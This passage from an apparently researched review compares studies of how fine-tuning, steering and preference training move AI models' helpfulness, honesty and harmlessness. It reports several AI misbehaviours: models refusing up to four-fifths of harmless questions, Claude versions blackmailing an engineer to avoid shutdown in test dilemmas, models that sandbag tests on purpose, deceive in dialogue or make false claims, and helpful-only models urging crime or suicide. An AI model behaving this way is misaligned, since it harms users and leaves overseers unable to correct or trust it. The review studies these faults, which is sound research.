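The researchers extend the explanation to ordinary fine-tuning, which often weakens refusals even when the training examples are harmless. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Probes fitted to the original models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in every fine-tuned version, including versions that complied with most of the harmful ones. The change appeared just before the answer began, where the internal activity for harmful requests had become more like that for harmless requests. This fits the idea that fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that produces refusals, but it leaves open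 whether truthfulness depends on the same mechanism.

The remedy that Mahmoud and colleagues propose works during fine-tuning. Each training step changes the model's parameters in a direction *g*. The researchers first identify internal features linked to refusal but not to false answers, and then remove the part of each step that would alter them:

g′ = g − Π(g)

Here Π(g) is the part of the step that lies along the refusal features. The model can still learn its new task from the rest of the step.

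They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on commonsense questions. Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters, raised the average score on seven tasks from 67.2% to 76.4%, but it also raised the AdvBench attack success rate from 0.8% to 2.9%. With the remedy, the task score was 75.1% and the attack success rate was 0.6%. When they mixed in harmful examples equal to a tenth of the data, the attack success rate was 55.2% with ordinary LoRA and 4.0% with the remedy. Results for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct were similar.

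This is good evidence that the remedy protects refusals during fine-tuning, but it does not show that the remedy removes the tradeoff with truthfulness. Ordinary LoRA lowered the score on the standard multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA from 34.8% to 33.2%, so truthfulness and safety both got slightly worse, and there was no tradeoff to remove. With the remedy the score was 36.5%, and the gain over the original 34.8% is about as large as the sampling error. The researchers did not apply the remedy to the steering experiment, where the large gains in accuracy and losses of safety occurred.

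### Mixed results on other models

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on three small models and measured side effects across nine areas, including refusal, bias and reasoning. Steering that reduced hallucination (false or unsupported statements) usually had small side effects. Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the model Mahmoud and colleagues used, was an exception. Steering it to stop contradicting the text in its prompt left it partly willing to answer harmful requests, more openly biased and worse at moral judgments, even when they steered it only on selected prompts.

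Siu and colleagues normally discarded any steering setting that changed the model's responses to ordinary instructions too much. Without that filter, steering had stronger effects on hallucination and refusal, but its side effects often more than doubled. Steering strength may therefore explain part of the disagreement with Mahmoud and colleagues, whose model also changed little at mild settings.

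Another experiment had the opposite result. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that teaches them to hallucinate. During fine-tuning, they added a "hallucination" direction to the model's activity so that training would build less of the trait into the parameters, then removed the direction afterwards. Compared with fine-tuning without steering, the strongest steering cut the attack success rate on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 91.2% to 6.3% in Qwen2.5 14B. Hallucination fell much less and stayed at 70% or above in all three models.

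Safety and truthfulness improved together here, but the baseline was unusual. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 61% of the HarmBench requests after training on the hallucination data, compared with 8% after training on data that teaches flattery. The hallucination data had evidently caused much of the compliance that steering then prevented. Each result comes from a single run.

Tang and colleagues also found that whether a tradeoff appears can depend on the choice of safety test. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B against flattery, the attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while unsafe compliance on XSTest, a different set of prompts, fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a related problem. A classifier for harmful content and a classifier for compliance gave different results for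 the same fine-tuned models, because a model can answer a dangerous request safely without refusing it.

### Training on general preferences

Steering is a research technique, and most developers shape assistants with preference data instead. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested how training on preference data affects several properties of a model. They used three Pythia models, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and the original Llama 7B. These models are now mainly of historical interest, but the experiment's design is useful because the researchers measured every model before this training, after its first stage and after its second.

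In the first stage the models learned to imitate the preferred answers in about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For the second stage, Li and colleagues used two methods separately. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is reinforcement learning against a reward model. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains on the pairs of answers directly, without a separate reward model. Averaged over the four models and both methods, the results were:

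- Machine ethics, the ability to recognize wrong acts, improved by 31%. Of 983 descriptions of wrong acts, the models had failed to condemn 56.8%. After training they failed on 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO.
- Truthfulness, measured as accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, fell by 25%.
- Stereotypical bias, the share of 1,152 biased statements that a model agreed with, rose by 150%, from below 40% to above 80%.
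- Privacy leakage rose by 12%. In this test a user told the model a piece of personal information, asked it to keep the information private and then asked for it.
- Toxicity barely changed.

These are all relative changes, so a 25% fall in truthfulness could be from 24% to 18%. If a developer left out bias and averaged the other four, counting improvements as positive, the result would be (31 − 25 − 12 + 0) / 4 = −1.5%. That looks like almost no change, although the models had become better at recognizing wrong acts and worse at giving true answers. With bias included, the average is −31%, which hides the improvement in ethics.

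The ethics and bias tests share a weakness. The correct answer in the ethics test was always "yes, this is wrong", while the bad answer in the bias test was always "yes, I agree". A model that learned to say "yes" more often would therefore improve on ethics and get worse on bias without any change in its moral judgment. To explain the bias results, Li and colleagues similarly suspect that training on helpfulness data made the models more inclined to agree with users.

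Most of the fall in truthfulness came from the first stage, in which the models imitated preferred answers. Flaws in the data may partly explain this, since Chehbouni and colleagues found that many of the preferred answers in Anthropic's harmlessness data were harmful or nonsensical. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that harmlessness itself reduces truthfulness.

Later work on newer models has found larger effects with measures that are closer to honesty. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports how often Llama 3 8B claimed that something had a good feature when the information it was given didn't support the claim. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when the information was negative, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when the truth was unknown. In the negative cases the model had been given the facts, so ignorance doesn't explain its false claims.

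In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied conversations in which one model pursues a goal in talking to another, such as persuading a buyer to visit a house. Eight models were deceptive in about 26% of their turns without being told to deceive. Models trained with human feedback were deceptive 43% of the time on average. These averages cover different models, so they don't isolate the effect of training, but they make it hard to argue that ordinary preference training is enough to make models honest. When Abdulhai and colleagues trained a model specifically against deception, it deceived 77.6% less than other instruction-tuned models.

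These results show that a model can become or remain dishonest after training that developers rely on for safety. They do not show a tradeoff between honesty and harmlessness, because an evaluator would need to measure harmlessness separately in the same models to know whether it had improved in exchange.

### Refusals of harmless factual questions

A model can also become less useful as a source of truth by declining to answer, even if it says nothing false. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, checked for this by using GPT-4o to detect refusals on TruthfulQA, where the questions are harmless and refusing is generally unnecessary.

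Their training method starts with a model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. They train one copy to prefer helpful answers and another, with the labels swapped, to prefer unhelpful ones. Subtracting the second copy's parameters from the first gives a "preference vector" for helpfulness. A second pair of copies gives one for harmlessness, and the researchers add both to the starting model:

θ(new) = θ(base) + η₁ × v(helpful) + η₂ × v(harmless)

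Each η sets the strength of a preference, and a developer can change it without retraining. Liang and colleagues compared this method with four other training methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The harmlessness scores come from a model trained on human safety judgments, and higher is better.

| Method | Harmlessness score | Refusals of harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| BFPO | −1.59 | 6.5% |
| DPO, safety first | −0.45 | 6.7% |
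| Preference vectors | 3.25 | 10.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.44 | 21.2% |
| Reward Soup | 5.57 | 18.9% |

The two methods with the best harmlessness scores both used reinforcement learning, and models trained with them refused about one harmless question in five. Liang and colleagues suspect that the training over-optimized for harmlessness, much as Bai and colleagues had seen happen with some of Anthropic's early assistants.

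The researchers had made their preference vectors with DPO, and they also made a set with PPO for comparison. On Llama 3.1 8B, the PPO version scored higher for helpfulness (2.47 against 2.00) and much higher for harmlessness (5.93 against 3.25). But it refused 69.8% of the harmless questions, compared with 10.1% for the DPO version. The PPO versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B refused 70.7% and 82.5% of these questions.

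For the two Llama models, publishing helpfulness and harmlessness separately would not have exposed the problem, because both scores improved. The helpfulness score probably improved because it came from prompts in a safety dataset, where caution is often appropriate. The problem appeared only in a test on ordinary questions. A truthfulness score that counts only false statements can also hide it, since a refusal contains none.

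Liang and colleagues also added a vector for honesty, which they define as recognizing the limits of one's knowledge and expressing uncertainty. On Llama 3.2 3B, the vectors for helpfulness and harmlessness had already raised the honesty score slightly, from −1.58 to −1.17. Adding the honesty vector raised it to 0.35 and lowered the harmlessness score only from 3.59 to 3.37, so honesty and harmlessness barely conflicted in this experiment.

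When the researchers instead added a preference for psychologically supportive answers, the honesty score did fall, to −1.86, which was below the starting model's score. The average of the four scores (helpfulness, harmlessness, support and honesty) still rose from 0.5 to 2.1, because the support score improved by more than eight points. The four scales are not really comparable, which is another reason to be wary of averaging them.

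### Four training methods on factuality and safety

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026), a paper at a student workshop of the computational linguistics conference EACL, compared PPO and DPO with two newer methods, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from single answers marked as desirable or undesirable, rather than from pairs. ORPO trains a model to imitate preferred answers and penalizes rejected ones. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 7B model on ordinary instructions, then used each of the four methods to train a copy of it on a mixture of ordinary and safety data.

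They tested safety on a dataset like the one used in training and on two unfamiliar ones. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that each model wrongly accepted, according to an LLM judge:

| Method | Familiar data | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 19.5 | 58.1 | 91.3 |
| ORPO | 8.5 | 41.6 | 45.8 |
| KTO | 4.0 | 28.6 | 34.3 |
| PPO | 5.2 | 17.9 | 2.0 |
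| DPO | 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 |

On the familiar data, KTO looks slightly safer than PPO. On DataAdvisor, it accepts 17 times as many harmful prompts.

The order is different for factuality, where DPO and KTO held up best on unfamiliar instructions. The share of answers that the judge found at least as factual as a reference fell by 10.3 points for DPO, 12.8 for KTO and 18.8 for PPO between the familiar instructions and one unfamiliar set. A developer choosing between KTO and PPO would therefore have to trade factuality against safety. DPO did well on both, so the tradeoff is avoidable, at least with this model and data. DPO's main weakness was that its answers were long-winded.

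Long answers may also have raised the factuality scores of DPO and KTO. The researchers define factuality as accuracy and completeness relative to the instruction, which is closer to helpfulness than to the truthfulness that TruthfulQA measures. The judge agreed with human annotators on 77.6% of factuality judgments and 98.4% of safety judgments, so the safety ranking is more reliable.

Janiak and colleagues found few false refusals, at most 5.2% for any of the four methods at the setting shown in the table. They had limited how far PPO could move the model from its starting point, because false refusals rose steeply beyond that limit. This may explain why their PPO model didn't show the extreme caution that Liang and colleagues saw in theirs. It also suggests that over-refusal depends more on how hard a developer trains the model than on the choice of PPO.

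### No direct test of lying after harmlessness training

Most of these experiments measure truthfulness or factuality, not honesty. They also use small open models, mostly with 14 billion parameters or fewer, that are far weaker than the leading assistants of late 2026. To find out whether harmlessness training affects honesty, researchers would have to test models before and after the training with something like MASK, which compares a model's statements under pressure with its beliefs. No study from 2026 appears to have done this.

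Several recent studies measure lying before and after an intervention, but the intervention targets honesty. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), three ways of steering Llama 3.3 70B toward honesty raised the share of honest answers on MASK from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%.

*Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) reports an even larger effect in Llama 3.1 8B. On 100 questions that came with an instruction to lie, the unedited model made clear false claims 68.4% of the time. Editing a small share of its parameters lowered the rate to 8.3%. A random edit of the same size lowered it only to 66.5%, so the improvement did not come from disturbing the model in general. The steering experiment of Mahmoud and colleagues had no such control.

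Training does not always have such clear effects. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that a model's deception rate was 21% before training, 23–25% after training that favored business goals, and 17–18% after training that favored honesty. The uncertainty ranges for the change after honesty training include zero, so that training may have had no effect.

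*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) comes closest to the missing experiment, because it uses the same technique to train for both harmlessness and honesty. Probes detect signs of harmful or dishonest output in a model's internal activity, and training then pushes the activity away from those signs. But the researchers trained different models for each goal: Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B without its usual refusals for harmlessness, and Qwen3 14B for honesty. They ran MASK on the Qwen model, and its honesty improved.

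One of their examples shows why MASK would have been worth running on the other two. The models trained for harmlessness rarely refused, and often treated harmful prompts as if they meant something innocent. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model said that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. A harmlessness test counts that answer as a success, but it would be dishonest if the model had recognized the request and was feigning a misunderstanding.

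## Training experiments in which the properties rise or fall together

A combined score loses little information when one cause moves helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness in the same direction. If all three improve, any average with positive weights improves too. A reader can't see how large each gain was, but won't mistake a worse model for a better one.

Some evidence for shared causes comes from models that go wrong in several ways at once. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing bad code or giving bad advice, makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, describes a related case. Models that learned to cheat on coding problems also became more deceptive, hallucinated more and sabotaged human oversight more, so the same training worsened their honesty, truthfulness and harmlessness.

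### Models trained never to refuse

Developers sometimes train "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, however harmful. They need such models to measure dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, because ordinary assistants often refuse the test questions. Helpful-only training is meant to lower harmlessness. In 2026, researchers in MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, two programs for people entering AI safety research, studied what else it changes.

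They tested five existing models. Three were helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The other two, Jinx 32B and an "abliterated" Qwen3.5 model, came from the Chinese Qwen family. "Abliterated" means that someone had edited the model's parameters to stop it from refusing requests.

Three of the five models showed some wider misalignment. Jinx was the worst, and its answers to ordinary open-ended questions included suggestions of dangerous or criminal acts and wishes for world domination. Helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much more rarely, and these were usually wishes for fewer restrictions so that it could assist people better. The abliterated Qwen model was also somewhat misaligned.

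Endorsing users' delusions was more common. Jinx, the abliterated Qwen model and the helpful-only versions of Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.5 all did it, including a model that the researchers did not list as broadly misaligned. They suggest that learning not to refuse harmful requests may also teach a model not to question absurd statements. Another fault bears on honesty. When a good result on an arithmetic test would hinder its assigned goal, helpful-only Opus 4.5 deliberately did badly much more often than the ordinary version. The other helpful-only models did this about as often as their ordinary counterparts, or less often.

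Only the developers know how most of these models were made, so the researchers also trained their own, starting from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. They used examples of compliance with harmful requests, along with mathematics problems to preserve general ability. The new models had many of the same faults, and their misalignment generally grew during training. As a control, the researchers replaced the compliance examples with the same amount of benign data. The control models still complied with few harmful requests and showed no egregious misalignment. The compliance examples therefore caused these faults, rather than fine-tuning itself, although the control covered only training on examples and not the reinforcement learning that followed.

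OpenAI's experience suggests a limit to that reassurance. A helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which the company used for internal tests, sometimes recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that the model did so more often after fine-tuning on benign data written by people. This is compatible with the finding that benign data did not create misalignment in ordinary assistants, because the helpful-only model already had the fault that the data amplified.

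Training a model only for helpfulness can weaken even part of its helpfulness. When a user mentioned a breakup or a bereavement and then asked about something else, ordinary assistants almost always expressed sympathy as well as answering, while many of the helpful-only models just answered the question.

### What character training repaired

The MATS and Anthropic researchers then wrote a description of a coherent, well-behaved helpful-only character and trained models on it. These models still complied with nearly all harmful requests, but they showed less misalignment in other areas. They were also less likely to disown a harmful answer when a user asked about it afterwards, and more likely to refuse when a developer instructed them to. The Qwen versions gave fewer censored answers on topics politically sensitive in China.

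The models were still sycophantic after training and often endorsed users' delusions, even though part of the training aimed to prevent this. The version with the most extensive character training also did badly on purpose more often in the arithmetic test, occasionally even when it had no assigned goal.

Compliance training damaged several properties together, but character training then restored some of them while harmful compliance stayed high, which complicates the case for a shared cause. The link between refusing and behaving well elsewhere therefore depends on the training method. A harmlessness score based on StrongREJECT, which the researchers used, would be about equally bad for the repaired and unrepaired models, so it would not distinguish a model that answers dangerous questions for a laboratory from one that also volunteers criminal advice.

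### Training that carried over to distant situations

The best evidence for joint improvement comes from work on Claude's conduct in fictional ethical dilemmas. In one, the model reads company emails and learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair. Some versions of Claude threatened to reveal the affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of preventing this and similar behavior, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Their main measure was the average misalignment rate across three scenarios, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

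Training on about 10,000 examples of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

A set about one twenty-eighth the size of the largest set of dilemmas worked equally well, although it looked quite different from the test. In these conversations, a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, but the assistant took no actions and faced no temptation itself. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated audit of misbehavior. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the misalignment rate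 was 19%.

In another experiment, training on both documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though few of the stories had anything to do with blackmail. The benefit persisted after reinforcement learning, and the models scored better on every measure in the tests of constitutional values and in a light version of the audit.

Training on data similar to the test was less reliable, because it lowered the misalignment rate in the dilemmas without improving the results of the separate audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly on synthetic dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. An average that included the blackmail test would therefore have overstated how much Sonnet 4.5 had improved.

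The results of Kutasov and colleagues only indirectly support the idea that honesty and harmlessness share causes. Blackmail, sabotage and framing someone all cause harm, and the last two usually require deceit. A single misalignment rate combines harm and deceit, so a lower rate doesn't show whether a model has become more honest or less willing to hurt people. The main results also don't compare the gains with any change in everyday helpfulness.

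Lindsey (2026), who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, gives a more recent and less optimistic assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other systems have attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic had used the methods of Kutasov and colleagues in every production model since Opus 4.5, so those methods evidently did not solve the problem.

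The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues themselves found that examples close to the test generalized poorly, and they warned that their tests could not rule out harmful behavior in other situations. Their models also gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what "you" believe, a sign that the models had not fully adopted the character. Their experiments show that carefully written data can produce broad improvement. Lindsey's assessment, a general one in a post about research priorities, suggests that developers should not assume their own training has done so.

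### Mixing data and merging models

*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports separate scores for each model's helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which neither the helpful-only study nor the work on Claude did. The paper, from Zhejiang University and the Chinese company Ant Group, appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It compares two ways of combining the properties in one model. A developer can mix the preference data for all of them and train once, or train several models separately and merge their parameters.

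The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct with DPO, using ten preference datasets. The table shows the effects of training for a single property. Higher is better in every column.

| Starting model and training | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safety | Answering harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no further training | 58.79 | 53.50 | 91.16 | 26.97 |
| Llama, helpfulness | 59.64 | 55.00 | 89.83 | 42.06 |
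| Llama, honesty | 58.98 | 54.67 | 92.18 | 21.95 |
| Llama, harmlessness | 58.82 | 53.33 | 92.36 | 27.92 |
| Mistral, no further training | 41.70 | 62.17 | 78.07 | 74.68 |
| Mistral, helpfulness | 42.48 | 60.60 | 74.84 | 80.67 |
| Mistral, honesty | 40.58 | 65.20 | 83.98 | 60.82 |
| Mistral, harmlessness | 41.90 | 59.00 | 85.43 | 69.54 |

The "helpfulness" score averages eight tests, seven of which cover mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming, so it mostly measures ability. The "honesty" score comes from a test of hallucination and is closer to truthfulness than to honesty. The last two columns come from Salad-Bench, which tests safety, and OR-Bench, which tests for over-refusal. Yang and colleagues average the two scores into one harmlessness score.

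They conclude that helpfulness training benefits all three properties, while honesty training and harmlessness training weaken each other. The separate scores support only part of this. Helpfulness training raised the harmlessness score of both models, but only because they refused fewer harmless prompts. Safety fell by 1.3 points in Llama and 3.2 points in Mistral. Mistral's honesty score also fell, so only Llama improved on all three properties, and only if over-refusal is counted as part of harmlessness.

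Honesty training had the reverse effect. It made both models more truthful and safer, with safety rising by 1.0 points in Llama and 5.9 in Mistral, but they also refused more harmless prompts. Their harmlessness scores fell, which on its own would look like a conflict between honesty and harmlessness. Harmlessness training lowered Mistral's honesty score by 3.2 points and barely changed Llama's.

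### How large the joint gains were

To compare mixing with merging, Yang and colleagues calculate the percentage change in each of the three scores and average the results:

gain = (Δhelpfulness + Δhonesty + Δharmlessness) / 3

On Llama, the best data mixture gained 10.16% and the best merged model, made with Yang and colleagues' own method, gained 14.97%. On Mistral, the gains were 1.53% and 3.36%. Merging was ahead by 4.8 and 1.8 percentage points, which matches the 2% to 5% advantage they report in their abstract.

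Most of the apparent joint improvement in the Llama result comes from a reduction in over-refusal. The merged model gained 1.41% in helpfulness, 8.79% in honesty and 34.72% in harmlessness, so harmlessness accounted for more than three quarters of the total. Within harmlessness, the score for answering harmless prompts rose from 26.97 to 69.27, while the safety score fell from 91.16 to 89.92. If harmlessness were measured by safety alone, the average gain would be 2.9% for the merged model and 2.5% for the best mixture, leaving merging with almost no advantage.

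The reduction in over-refusal is still valuable, because Llama 3 had been refusing most of the harmless prompts on this test and the merged model became far more useful with only a small loss of safety. But the gain is more in helpfulness than in harmlessness, and the combined score obscures where it came from.

On Mistral, the best merged model improved in helpfulness, safety and over-refusal, but its honesty score fell slightly, from 62.17 to 61.50. None of the three mixtures or 13 merged models had a higher honesty score than the model they started from. One merging method, DELLA Ties, lowered honesty from 62.17 to 56.10, but its combined gain was still +0.69% because helpfulness and harmlessness rose. A reader who saw only that figure would think the model had improved slightly.

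Another Mistral model, trained on data labelled for both helpfulness and harmlessness, lost 11.6 points of honesty, but its combined score fell by only 2.35%. The same data raised all three of Llama's scores, for a combined gain of 9.68%, so whether the properties rise or fall together can depend on the model as well as the data.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers count as harmlessness. In Yang and colleagues' scores, training for helpfulness appears to improve harmlessness when the measure includes over-refusal, but it makes both models slightly less safe when the measure covers only dangerous answers.

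A broad change of character may also have different effects from a narrow edit. A model that learns why certain conduct is wrong could apply the reason to both lies and dangerous requests, while an edit aimed at one behavior may accidentally change others. For example, in the steering experiments on Llama 3, accuracy rose as refusals collapsed. Kutasov and colleagues tested the difference most directly by comparing examples of good conduct with examples that also taught reasons. The helpful-only study tested it by adding character training to compliance training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models can adopt different values after identical alignment training if they were earlier trained on different descriptions of their intended character.

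These experiments are good evidence that broad training generalizes better, but they don't establish that it removes tradeoffs. Character training left sycophancy in place and sometimes increased deliberate underperformance. Narrow changes don't always cause a tradeoff, since steering against hallucination during fine-tuning also made several models safer. A direct test would apply a narrow edit for truthfulness and broad character training to separate copies of the same model, then score helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness separately.

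A model's starting distance from the Pareto front may also matter, since only a model off the front can improve on everything at once. This fits the results for Llama and Mistral. Llama began with a score of 27 for answering harmless prompts and made large combined gains. Mistral began at 75 and made small gains, with a loss of honesty. But the two models differ in many other ways, and Yang and colleagues did not vary the distance from the front. A proper test would train copies of one model to different starting levels and then give them all the same further training.

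Room for improvement cannot be the whole explanation, because the steering experiments also used Llama 3 8B Instruct, and the same model showed a severe tradeoff in one study and joint gains in the other. Its room for improvement did, however, differ greatly between tests. It complied with fewer than 1% of the harmful requests in the steering experiments, so its safety could hardly improve there, but it refused far too many harmless prompts in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

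More recent work suggests that many models still have room to improve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods against ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods significantly reduced every fault while largely preserving general ability, and they also worked in separate audits and on larger models. Experienced researchers did less well on the same task (28 people, with up to eight hours each). Because each agent worked on one fault at a time, the results show that a fix need not reduce general ability much, but not that a fix for deception also makes a model safer, or the reverse.

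The remaining candidate is the difference between sincerity and correctness. Training that makes a model more careful could reduce both dangerous answers and factual errors without making it less willing to say things it does not believe. Truthfulness and harmlessness would then rise together while honesty stayed the same or fell. None of the comparisons between cases where the properties move together and cases where they move in opposite directions tests this. Yang and colleagues measured hallucination, and the helpful-only study recorded whether models endorsed delusions, not whether they believed them.

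## Whether the properties vary independently across models

Training experiments change one model at a time. Researchers can also score many finished models and check whether those that do well on one property do well on the others. If they do, a single combined score ranks the models about as well as three separate ones. Most of this work compares each property with general capability, meaning performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and reasoning. A more capable model could be both more helpful and more truthful because it knows more.

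### Safety tests that track capability

In 2024, when developers often cited benchmark gains as progress on safety, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked how many of those benchmarks mostly measured capability. Ren also led the later work on MASK. The study covered 26 chat models, including Llama 3 70B and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, all of them now long outdated. The method had three steps:

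1. Put the models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks in a table, with one row per model, and rescale each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Find the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out the most. This is the first principal component. It accounted for 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capability score. Llama 3 70B scored 4.58 and the small Qwen model −7.56.
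3. For each safety benchmark, with higher scores meaning safer, compute the rank correlation with the capability score. A value of 1 means that both scores put the models in the same order, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common falsehoods | 0.81 |
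| MT-Bench | An LLM judge likes the replies | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | People prefer the replies | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoids stereotyped guesses | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68. By that standard, ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench were nearly capability tests themselves, and a developer could have raised all three scores by training a larger model. None of the benchmarks in the table measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests, so they cover only part of harmlessness.

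Ren and colleagues class the negative correlations with capability as low, because a developer can't improve those scores just by making a model more capable. But the correlation of −0.67 for sycophancy is strong. Capability predicted sycophancy about as well as one capability benchmark predicted another, and more capable models were more sycophantic.

These figures also limit how two properties can relate to each other. If two scores correlate with capability at *a* and *b* across the same models, the correlation between them must lie in the range

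ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

The range is 0.28 to 1.00 for MT-Bench and TruthfulQA, so helpfulness and truthfulness rose together. It is −0.98 to −0.11 for TruthfulQA and resistance to sycophancy, so models with higher truthfulness scores tended to tell users what they wanted to hear more often. An average of MT-Bench and TruthfulQA would therefore have mostly measured capability and favored the more sycophantic models.

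### One general factor, and what it leaves out

Later studies used factor analysis, which estimates how much of the variation in many scores a few unobserved factors can explain. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variation, and every benchmark's correlation with that factor, called its loading, was above 0.76. An average of the ten scores would therefore lose little information about how the models rank. But all ten benchmarks measure capability, so the result doesn't justify adding honesty or harmlessness to the same average.

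Even among capability tests, the general factor may be weaker than it looks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that, unlike human test-takers, models are not independent of one another. Later models generally do better than early ones on all the tests, which inflates correlations in any sample that spans several years. Within shorter periods, the first component of four benchmarks explained 92% of the variation for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% for those released from September 2024 on, when models specialized in reasoning arrived. The two groups contain only eight and four models, so the decline is only suggestive.

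*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) did include TruthfulQA. Federiakin analyzed the scores of 3,792 models on the first version of the Hugging Face leaderboard, a public ranking that averaged six benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks had loadings above 0.9 on a single factor. TruthfulQA had the lowest loading, 0.65, so the factor explained only 43% of its variation. Federiakin concludes that TruthfulQA reflects a distinct aspect of performance. But the mathematics test GSM8K had the second-lowest loading, 0.74, so a low loading alone doesn't show that a benchmark measures something other than ability.

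A more interesting result appeared when Federiakin let pairs of benchmarks share variation beyond the general factor. TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, had a residual correlation of −0.56. Among models with the same general ability, those that did better on HellaSwag tended to do worse on TruthfulQA. Across all the models, the estimates still imply a positive correlation:

0.934 × 0.656 − 0.564 × √(0.127 × 0.570) = 0.46

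The first product is the part due to general ability (the two loadings multiplied), and the second is the residual part. Federiakin suggests that common sense can conflict with factual accuracy, since TruthfulQA asks about things that many people get wrong. The exact numbers are uncertain because the statistical model fits the data poorly even after this change. The pattern matters more here, because a reader who saw only the positive correlation would not suspect that, at a given level of ability, one score tends to fall as the other rises.

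The second version of the leaderboard has no truthfulness test, but it includes IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as ending a reply with a certain phrase. Among 1,543 models, IFEval's loading was about 0.59. Following instructions is part of helpfulness, so helpfulness isn't simply capability either.

### How MASK scores a lie

A model can do well on TruthfulQA by knowing more, so these analyses reveal little about honesty. MASK measures honesty by comparing a model's statements under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. Suppose a model has to draft a leaflet for a group that wants US poverty to look worse than it is. The true rate in 2020 was 11.4%. If the model believes 11.4% and writes 20%, it has lied. If it believes 15% and writes 15%, it is honest but inaccurate. If it names no figure, or its neutral answers disagree and so show no stable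 belief, MASK counts the result as an evasion.

The honesty score is the share of all examples in which the model did not lie:

honesty = 1 − lies / examples

In some examples the prompt itself supplies the facts, so the tester skips the neutral questions.
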